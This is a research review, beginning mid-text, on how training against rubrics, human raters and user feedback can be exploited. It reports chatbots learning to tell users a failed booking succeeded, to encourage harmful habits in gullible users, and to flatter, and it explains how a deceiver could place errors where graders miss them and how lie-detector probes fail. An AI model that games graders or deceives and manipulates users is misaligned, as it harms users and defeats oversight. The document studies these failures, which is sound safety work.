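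If a vague remark about regional guidelines earns the same credit as asking for the patient's location, the model gets no extra reward for asking. Fan and Yoon found that correcting a single mistaken credit could move an answer's score from above the average for its question to below it, so training would discourage the answer instead of reinforcing it.

### High scores for worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether better rubric scores meant better answers when the grader was fairly accurate. They compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong grader to those of the original model on 500 questions. The three reference models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it.

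The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the answers nearly tripled in length. The strong grader still helped, because overall quality fell about twice as much with the weak one.

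The likely explanation resembles the worked example above. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify nearly 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded accuracy or leaving out something undesirable. Listing the facts a good answer should include is easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong, rambling or overconfident. During training, the share of items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that rewarded including something, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% for the rest. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers such as "consult a doctor", which a model can add to any answer without knowing any more medicine.

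As answers to a given question satisfied more presence items during training, they also tended to get longer and make more claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of presence items satisfied. This suggests that the rubric encouraged the model to say more, with roughly the usual rate of error, rather than to make especially unreliable claims.

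This evidence is correlational. Nobody trained a second model on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the loss of quality would disappear. The evidence also depends on model judges whose instructions were not neutral. When judging without a rubric, they were told to rate conciseness, to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they penalize the kind of answer the rubric had encouraged, so the 78.4% partly reflects their wording. The loss was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's overall rating was 0.24 points below the original's, compared with 1.02 points on the main set.

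### Do experts judge better without a rubric?

*JudgmentBench* tested whether lawyers judge quality more accurately with or without a rubric, using 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write work at three levels of quality, then checked whether the lawyers' judgments matched the intended order. For each task, a lawyer either scored three outputs using a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs and picked the better one.

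In direct comparisons, lawyers preferred the output of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores ranked it higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. When the researchers pooled the judgments for each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. One reason the rubrics did poorly is that individual items gave outputs of different quality levels the same score about three-quarters of the time.

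Length complicates the result because the better outputs were usually longer. The researchers rewrote the lower-quality outputs to reverse which output in each pair was longer, then collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If the same share applied to the overall figure, it would fall from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' result. That adjustment may be too large, since thorough legal work often needs more words and rubric scores may also benefit from length. The estimate also assumes that being longer helps a better output as much as being shorter hurts it.

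The study also doesn't show that direct comparison would be safer for training, since nobody had optimized these outputs against either method. A model trained on such comparisons could easily exploit length. Tripathi and colleagues also found that superficial changes swayed model graders more when they compared outputs side by side than when they scored them separately, which is another reason to doubt that comparison would be safer.

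*JudgmentBench* also suggests caution about adding penalties to fix a rubric. Its rubrics already subtracted points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. When GPT-5.4 graded, these deductions canceled out the extra points that better outputs earned, and its scores followed the intended order much more closely once the deductions were removed. Removing them made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

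### Repairing the rubric before training

One remedy is to look for loopholes before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer gets full marks under a rubric that checks only the name of the capital.

The RubricArmor method has one model write a flawed answer that satisfies every rubric item. A separate judge confirms that the flaw is serious, and another model then revises the rubric. The new version must give the flawed answer a lower score and pass a review that checks whether it keeps the valid items. The cycle repeats up to seven times. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 items to 4.7, so the improvement came mostly from making items more precise rather than adding new ones.

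The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question reached 70.1%. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing flawed answers.

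The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small models, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It led in all the comparisons that corrected for length or style, which is indirect evidence that its models relied less on padding. But the study didn't measure how often the trained models earned credit they didn't deserve. The attacking model was also prompted to deceive, so the loopholes it finds may differ from those that models would learn to exploit during training.

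### Hiding items during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left the rubrics unchanged but hid a random 30% or 50% of the items at each training step. Many rubrics share generic items such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. If the item sometimes doesn't count, the summary raises the score less reliably. At each step, all answers to the same question are scored on the same subset of items, so their scores remain comparable.

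GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen3 models' answers during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked their answers to questions from other collections. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. In science, every late answer reached the length limit.

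Hiding half the items softened the decline. These are results for the largest model, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% hidden | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the stronger grader | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Late score from the stronger grader | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Items credited only by the training grader, late in training | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

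Even with dropout, the science score fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without it. Hiding similar items together helped further. If two items reward the same thing and each is independently hidden half the time, both disappear only 25% of the time, so the trick usually still earns something. Grouping them raises the chance that both disappear to 50%.

Dropout can't correct a badly weighted rubric. If training hides one of the four items in the worked example at random, the answer with three mentions and a falsehood still beats the careful answer in three of the four cases. It loses only when the hidden item is the mention that the careful answer lacks.

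Since the best scores with and without dropout were close, stopping training at the right time might achieve much of the same benefit. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the training grader's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader. The model writes answers given the rubric, and the researchers compare how probable those answers are under the model with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. But the signal uses answers written to the rubric as its standard, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

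### Rewriting the rubric during training

A rubric can also change as the model changes. In Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, the grader scores each item on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. After each stage of training, the method adds weight to the kinds of item that the model fails most often and rewrites ambiguous items. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The method keeps a rewrite only if it brings the grading closer to that of a reference panel and preserves the original requirement.

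On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, three models scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points higher with MetaRubric than with standard training and a fixed grader. The questions have known answers, so these gains don't depend on a model's judgment. The largest gain looks less impressive when MetaRubric is compared with the other training algorithms that Fan and Yoon tested, the best of which came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of it on this test without revising any rubrics. Fan and Yoon ran each setup only once, so differences that small could be chance.

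The final rubrics worked less well than the original ones when used from the start of training. A fresh model that Fan and Yoon trained on the final rubrics scored 9.0 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6 for standard training with the original rubrics and 13.0 for the full method, which keeps revising the rubrics during training. Fan and Yoon suggest that the items emphasized late in training suit the errors a model makes at that stage. The fresh model also trained without the continuing revisions, so the experiment doesn't show which items were unhelpful early on.

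*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) goes further and has a model write new rubric items for each set of current answers. An item that every answer satisfies can't guide training, so the item writer's reward is higher for items that divide the answers. If a share p of the answers satisfies an item, the reward is proportional to p(1 − p), which is zero when all or none of them do and highest when half do. That reward alone would also favor trivial distinctions, such as whether an answer uses bullet points, so the researchers also trained the item writer to reproduce known rankings of other answers.

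A model trained this way won 67.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chatbot answers, while a model trained on fixed rubrics from a much larger rubric writer won 58.5%. When training continued, an item writer updated on the model's latest answers produced larger gains than its previous version did. Model judges assessed these answers, and the study didn't measure exploitation. Frequent updates may remove an exploit that every current answer shares, because an item that rewards the exploit no longer separates the answers. If half the answers used an exploit, an item rewarding it would get the maximum score on the p(1 − p) test, and only the known rankings would discourage the item writer from producing that item.

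## Do fatigue and differences between raters create weaknesses that training can use?

Training can use raters' fatigue only if it shifts their judgments in the same direction, because a model has no information about which raters are tired. People's judgments sometimes shift as they work, but no one has yet measured whether tired raters reward different features than rested ones. Differences between raters are a more serious weakness when something in the conversation reveals them. In simulations, models learned to give harmful answers mainly to the users who would reward such answers.

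### Fatigue that a model can't see

Training can only move all of a model's answers toward what raters reward on average, because the model can't time padded answers for the end of a rater's shift. Fatigue therefore matters only through its effect on that average.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, let the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ depend on the rater's state, s:

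p_s = σ(r(y | s) − r(y′ | s))

Here r is how highly the rater values an answer in state s, and σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the earlier reward-model formula. The reward model isn't given s, so it learns the average of p_s over all the states in which raters worked. If a share f of the verdicts come from tired raters, and tiredness changes the probability by δ, the average shifts by fδ.

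Suppose raters compare a sound, short answer with a padded one, and rested raters choose the padded one 40% of the time. Tired raters might guess, choosing it 50% of the time, or they might favor length and choose it 70% of the time:

| Share of verdicts from tired raters | Padded answer wins, if tired raters guess | Padded answer wins, if tired raters favor length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
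| 20% | 42% | 46% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 80% | 48% | 64% |

If tired raters guess, the signal weakens and the developer needs more verdicts, but the padded answer never becomes the favorite. If tired raters favor length, the padded answer becomes the favorite once they supply more than a third of the verdicts, and collecting more verdicts of the same kind doesn't help.

Smaller shifts can matter too. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, a shift from 50% to 53% makes the reward model score the favored answer about 0.12 higher than its rival. If training carries a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model, ideal training then multiplies the favored answer's odds against its rival by e^(0.12/λ). When λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

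Tired raters may favor long answers because they check correctness less, even if they like length no more than before. Suppose a rested rater gives correctness 2 points and length 1, and so prefers a correct short answer to a wrong long one. If tiredness cuts the value of correctness to half a point and leaves length at 1, the same rater prefers the wrong answer. A change in overall strictness, by contrast, doesn't affect comparisons, because it raises or lowers both answers' values equally. It can change scores when raters grade one answer at a time, but it favors no particular feature if they see the answers in random order.

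Hiring more raters may not expose a shared bias, since raters often work for the same firms under similar conditions. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters together provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average bias harder to measure but doesn't increase it. Testing the reward model on new verdicts from the same workforce wouldn't expose the bias either, because those verdicts would contain it too.

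Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on distress. They suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that validate a person's feelings at once and delay any advice. They offer a plan for auditing this hypothesis but have not measured the effect. Their values for f and δ are illustrative, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not from comparing chatbot answers. Testing their most direct prediction, that the preference for validation grows with a rater's exposure to disturbing content, would require companies' private records. Their proposed pilot study would compare three training stages of an open model on 200 prompts to test whether their measures of emotional style work, but it would not show what caused any differences.

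Under their hypothesis, distressing prompts cause the strain, so the prompt would be a partial clue to the rater's otherwise hidden state. A model could then learn to give more validating responses to those prompts alone.

### How verdicts change as people work

Evidence from data labeling is mixed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Over seven batches and about ten weeks, the students' agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.60. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as labeling without much thought. The students also sped up, but mostly before agreement fell.

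The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that coursework spread the later batches out. Because the early batches were the most synchronized, it is hard to separate the effect of scheduling from that of fatigue. Students who labeled a tweet within a minute of each other may also have been sitting together. The procedure hid their labels from one another, but they could still have talked.

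Falling agreement is poor evidence of a weakness that training could use. If all three students had drifted toward the same label, they would probably have kept agreeing. The decline looks more like noise, or like the students drifting in different directions.

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found hardly any decline in accuracy over time in nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Among workers who completed at least 100 rounds of a task, accuracy went from 97.9% at the start of their time on it to 96.6% at the end for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about images, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other workers' answers.

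These workers could stop whenever they got tired, which a rater on a fixed shift can't do. In the checking task, accuracy also meant agreement with the majority, so a bias that most workers shared would have counted as accuracy. *Social Turing Tests (2012)*, a study of how well people spot fake social-media profiles, did find that crowd workers became less accurate, while experts sped up over the session without losing accuracy.

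Researchers have also measured how exam marking and radiology change over a session. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) bases its main analysis on about 10 million human-graded assignments at an American university. The 50th to 60th assignments in a grader's queue scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten. Comments became more negative, and students asked for regrades more often, even after the researchers accounted for the lower scores. The grading software listed students by surname, which put those late in the alphabet at a disadvantage. When graders worked from Z to A, the disadvantage moved to students early in the alphabet, which is good evidence that the order itself mattered.

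Radiologists changed in the opposite direction. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analyzed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from 1.07 million women. At the start of a session, the experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests. By the 200th case without a break of at least 20 minutes, they recalled 3.24%. Their time per case also fell from 74 seconds to 55, but the rate at which they detected cancer did not measurably change. The researchers think the experts had become less willing to recall women but could distinguish cancer from healthy tissue as well as before.

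Ability can decline too. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes an experiment in which 40 readers looked for bone fractures before and after a day of clinical work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Markers found more fault as they went on, while radiologists found less, so neither study helps much in predicting whether a rater reviewing programs would start to approve more wrong ones or fewer. To exploit fatigue, training would need tired people to give more credit than rested ones for length, confidence or a familiar format, and none of these studies measured whether they do.

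Some evidence suggests that raters share biases that have no established link to fatigue. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people judging chatbot answers tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so their ratings were not just noise that averages out.

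Part of this link may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether leaving out such raters would produce a better reward model. In another dataset, they found a rater who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Tiredness is one of many possible explanations.

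### When a model can tell who is grading

Paid raters usually judge conversations they took no part in, so the model has no information about the raters. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are easier to exploit because the model sees their messages and sometimes stored notes about them.

Suppose 2% of users would approve a harmful answer 90% of the time, and everyone else would approve it 5% of the time. If nothing distinguishes the two groups, the harmful answer's average approval is 6.7%, and training should make it rare. If a cue identifies the 2%, the model earns the most approval by giving the harmful answer only to them.

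Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Another model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot toward the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the bottom-rated sixteenth, to imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They used four settings:

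| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success, avoid the subject or discourage the booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

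The chatbot had mostly behaved well before training, but these behaviors appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the behavior didn't depend on differences between users, because they all had the same blind spot, as with Lang and colleagues' assistant that hides its error messages. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it questioned the plan instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

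In the therapy setting, the researchers also mixed two kinds of user. The first kind rewarded the chatbot for supporting a harmful habit, and their background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The second kind rewarded good advice, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were of the first kind, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others good advice.

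In a follow-up with equal numbers of easily swayed users and others, the only difference in the notes was that the easily swayed users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this unrelated cue to target the easily swayed users, even faster than when the notes described them as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful at first.

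In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages and had no notes, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily swayed users and 20% of conversations with the others. Removing personal notes would therefore make targeting less precise but would not prevent it, and some of the harm would spread to other users.

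### Why tests and filters missed it

This behavior is hard to see in averages because few conversations contain it. If a chatbot gives harmful answers in 90% of conversations with 2% of users, that is only 1.8% of all conversations. Average user satisfaction may even rise, because those users like the answers.

Standard tests may not contain the relevant cues. Williams and colleagues gave their chatbots existing tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language. Chatbots trained entirely on easily swayed users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were easily swayed, the scores showed no difference. A developer would be more likely to find the problem by inspecting conversations like those used in training, separately for each kind of user.

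The researchers first tried to prevent the behavior by mixing standard safety examples into the training. This had little effect on the harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's test scores, which would have given the developer more confidence in a chatbot that was still harmful.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming false success and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

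These results show what a chatbot can learn in training if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the simulation were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice tended to be pleased with the outcome. The background notes reliably indicated how a user would rate the chatbot, whereas real people's traits predict their ratings less reliably. The 2% result relied on descriptions of gullibility, and the color result relied on an even mix of users, so it is unclear whether a chatbot would learn an arbitrary cue like color from a group as small as 2%.

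Harmful behavior also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. More capable models might pick up cues from fewer examples, but their safety training might be harder to undo.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, described earlier, is evidence from a deployed system that training on user feedback can contribute to sycophancy. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

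As in the simulations, the usual measures gave little warning. OpenAI launched the update despite its expert testers' doubts, and later said this had been the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

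OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when trial results are good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help with answers that please users at first and disappoint them later, but it would help less with false claims that users never discover.

OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from them. It doesn't show targeting either, since OpenAI described a general change in the model's behavior. But the company had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Williams and colleagues presented their users' traits to the chatbot as this kind of stored memory. Sending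 the same message with different stored memories would directly test for targeting, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention such a test.

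## Does a model told to deceive find the same weaknesses?

A model told to deceive can find some of a grader's weaknesses, but no published study appears to have tested whether training would find the same ones. Such a test would compare prompted deceivers with models trained against the same graders. The nearest studies compare instructed or planted deception with lies and errors that arise without it. They suggest that instruction mainly makes lies more frequent, and that a detector that works on planted deception may fail on errors left by training.

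### Why researchers use prompted deceivers

Prompting a model to deceive takes a few sentences of instruction and no training run. The researcher also chooses the false claim in advance, so nobody has to work out afterward whether the output is wrong. Training costs much more. When Chandna and colleagues retrained a small model with full-length stories, each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics chips. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents with and without instructions to lie. The simulated customers and grading cost about $12 per model for roughly 1,000 conversations, not including the cost of running the agents.

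Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people prefer false answers that support a user's mistake. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and had a model write a false answer supporting each one and a correction. For the false answers, they told the model that its goal was to "deceive and fool humans" and that the deception should be subtle. Five crowd workers per misconception then picked the response they thought was better, without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

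The false answers in that study came from both prompting and selection. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 deceptive answers and kept the one that scored highest with a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons. By the formula given earlier, that is about 7.3 units of KL divergence, more than twice as much as picking the best of 64. The crowd workers therefore judged deceptive answers that had been strongly selected by a model trained to imitate human raters. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover also combined prompting with another method, since it was prompted to plant a flaw and training then made the flaws subtler. RubricArmor's attacking model, which searches rubrics for loopholes, comes closer to deceiving through prompting alone.

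### The case for a gap

A model told to deceive can use what its training text contains about persuasion, such as confident wording and impressive statistics, but it doesn't learn which of its attempts a particular group of raters accepted. Training on those raters' judgments can preserve errors they missed, even when they couldn't explain why they missed them. Wen and colleagues object that many studies of planted deception assume their conclusions also apply to deception that nobody intended.

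Selection by a grader can even favor a prompted deceiver's truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, to pick among the answers of a model told to deceive. The model sometimes answered truthfully anyway, and the preference model was more likely to pick a truthful answer when it had more answers to choose from. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks from 4,096 answers were still deceptive, compared with about 25% for an ideal grader that picked a truthful answer whenever there was one. Training against this preference model would probably have removed many of the deceiver's lies and kept the ones that scored well. A study of the deceiver's unselected answers would include both kinds of lies.

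### The case against a gap

A capable model can tailor its errors to the grading protocol if the researcher describes the protocol to it. If raters have 45 seconds, it can put the error near the end of a long solution. If it has the rubric, it can satisfy every item and make its mistake where no item applies. If graders try only small inputs, it can write a program that fails on large ones. Training for approval might never lead to these exploits if the starting model almost never produces them.

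A model told to deceive may also do more harm. Training favors any error that graders miss, however trivial, so it may produce a program that misprints a date in leap years. A model told to deceive can look for the most damaging errors, such as a security hole, and choose the one that seems easiest to hide.

The answer depends mainly on how fully researchers can describe a grader's weaknesses to the model. They can easily tell it that raters have ten minutes and can run the code. They could also tell it that raters prefer simple tests, as Wen and colleagues' pilot study found. But they can't describe a habit that nobody has noticed. A model might still infer such habits from what it has learned about people, and a more capable model would presumably do this better.

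### How often, which kind and how convincing

A comparison between a prompted deceiver and a trained model has to separate how often errors occur, which kinds occur, and how often graders accept each kind. Let E be the share of outputs that are wrong, sₖ the share of wrong outputs with an error of kind k, and aₖ the share of those that graders accept. Then

accepted wrong outputs = E × (s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …)

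and the sum in parentheses is the false positive rate. In this invented example, each model writes 100 programs:

| | Prompted deceiver | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 100 | 20 |
| Share of those that fail on ordinary inputs | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those that fail only on rare inputs | 50% | 90% |
| Graders accept, if the program fails on ordinary inputs | 10% | 20% |
| Graders accept, if it fails only on rare inputs | 50% | 80% |
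| False positive rate | 30% | 74% |
| Accepted wrong programs | 30 | about 15 |

The model told to deceive gets twice as many wrong programs past the graders as the trained model does, because it follows an instruction to be wrong every time. Graders catch 70% of its wrong programs but only 26% of the trained model's. A researcher who studied only the deceiver would therefore overestimate both how often wrong programs get through and the share that graders catch.

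Part of the difference in the false positive rate comes from the mix of errors. If the deceiver had the trained model's mix but its own acceptance rates, its false positive rate would be 46%. The rest of the gap, from 46% to 74%, arises because graders accept the trained model's errors more often within each category. That can happen because selection also acts within categories. For example, among programs that fail on rare inputs, selection may favor those with tidy output. With finer categories, more of the gap would count as a difference in mix.

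Problem difficulty can also distort the comparison. A model trained for approval mostly fails on hard problems, where graders struggle too. A model told to deceive also deliberately gives wrong answers to easy problems, and graders may catch those simply because they know the right answer.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

Researchers could collect wrong programs for the same problems from three versions of one model. They would train the first on raters' verdicts. They would tell the second to plant a subtle bug, without describing the raters. They would give the third the same instruction, along with the time limit, the raters' instructions and examples of tests that raters had written. New raters from the same pool would grade all the programs under the same protocol, without knowing which version wrote each one.

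If the trained model finds weaknesses that a description leaves out, raters should accept its errors more often than the informed deceiver's. If they accept the informed deceiver's errors at least as often, and the kinds of error are similar, a good description could replace training under that protocol. If the rates match but the kinds of error differ, the deceiver has found other weaknesses, and a fix based on its errors might not prevent the trained model's errors.

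The analysis should cover only problems that the trained version gets wrong, so that the deceivers' bugs in easy problems don't count. Experts should also rate how much damage each bug would do, since a deceiver might plant fewer convincing bugs but more damaging ones. The researchers would also have to vary the protocol to learn whether the errors fit one specific protocol.

### More lies, but not more convincing ones

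None of the existing studies varies the grading protocol, so they can show differences between kinds of deception but not whether a model told to deceive finds the weaknesses of a particular protocol.

The study of customer-service agents gives the clearest figures on frequency. Its KnownLieBench benchmark includes 64 cases in which a written policy entitles the customer to something, such as a refund to a credit card. A neutral question first checks that the agent's model has this information. The agent then talks to a simulated customer, who can look up the policy. In one setting, the agent receives a private note that card refunds hurt its performance record, with no mention of lying. In the other, the note instructs the agent to deny that a card refund is available and invent a plausible reason, with sample replies. Another model reads the conversation and marks false claims.

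With a customer who started out distrustful, instruction raised the lying rate of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, from 9.4% to 87.5%. The published percentages correspond to these counts, each out of 64 conversations:

| Customer's initial trust | Lies with an incentive only | Of those, successful | Lies when instructed | Of those, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 3 | 56 | 3 |
| Medium | 8 | 5 | 56 | 4 |
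| High | 10 | 7 | 55 | 14 |

In most of the benchmark, a lie succeeds if the customer doesn't detect it and doesn't get what the policy promises. With distrustful customers, the instruction to deceive produced nine times as many lies but no more successful ones. Eleven other models lied in at least 20% of conversations with these customers when they had an incentive to lie but no instruction to. Their lies succeeded about 18% of the time without the instruction and 5% with it. With trusting customers, the figures were 58% and 43%. There were exceptions, and some models told too few lies without the instruction for their success rates to be reliable.

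These figures don't show that instructing a model to lie makes it worse at lying in the same situation. With only an incentive, the agent could lie only when a lie seemed plausible, while an instructed agent had to lie even when a lie was unlikely to work. The instructions also steered it toward a flat denial, which a customer could check against the policy. Comparing only cases in which the agent lied in both settings would help separate these explanations.

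The kinds of lie also differed. Instructed agents more often invented policies, left out relevant facts or pressured the customer, but they stated false facts slightly less often than agents without the instruction. The sample replies may partly explain this. The incentive setting also gave agents some encouragement, since the note for refund cases included a direction to avoid a card refund "by any means available to you in the conversation".

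Instructing a model to deceive in a test can also understate how often lies occur, if the model refuses. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 told no lies in the scored cases, whether it had only an incentive to lie or was instructed to, and Claude Opus 4.8 told one in each setting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% of conversations with distrustful customers when it had only an incentive, and in 86% when instructed.

In the same study, training seemed to make a model's lies more successful without making them more common, but this is weak evidence that selection favored convincing lies. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on conversations chosen by whether a judge had found a lie in them. In conversations without an incentive, the success rate of its lies rose from 41% to about 77%, with a wide margin of error. The lying rate under an incentive didn't clearly change. Success rose by about the same amount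 whether the researchers had chosen conversations with lies or without them, so they attribute the increase to fine-tuning on such conversations rather than to the behavior it rewarded.

### A detector that worked on planted deception

The detector that Wen and colleagues tried on their approval-trained model was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random bad output as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing scores 50%. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained an earlier probe on just two examples, the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" It scored 99.3% on a sleeper agent, a model fine-tuned to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Wen and colleagues made the probe more flexible and tried many settings, but even their best result on the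 approval-trained model was close to guessing.

They suggest that unintended deception may be inherently different from planted deception. Alternatively, the approval-trained model's wrong outputs may have been honest mistakes, which a lie detector isn't designed to detect.

Given the doubts about the training, this explanation is especially likely for the reading questions, because the model had usually seen too little of the story to know the answer. Missing text explains less for programs, which Wen and colleagues mainly discuss when describing the probe test, because most of the problem descriptions were complete. A small model could still write a subtle bug without representing it as a bug. If Chandna and colleagues are right that the flawed setup planted the misleading behavior, the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary training. It would still show that a probe can succeed on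 one model with planted misleading behavior and fail on another.

The probe may also be unreliable. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on answers from models told to play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. MacDiarmid and colleagues' original probe had an AUROC of only 55% on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe of this type can fail on prompted falsehoods too, so its failure on Wen and colleagues' model may have little to do with how the errors arose. Their more flexible version might have done better on the characters, but nobody has reported that test.

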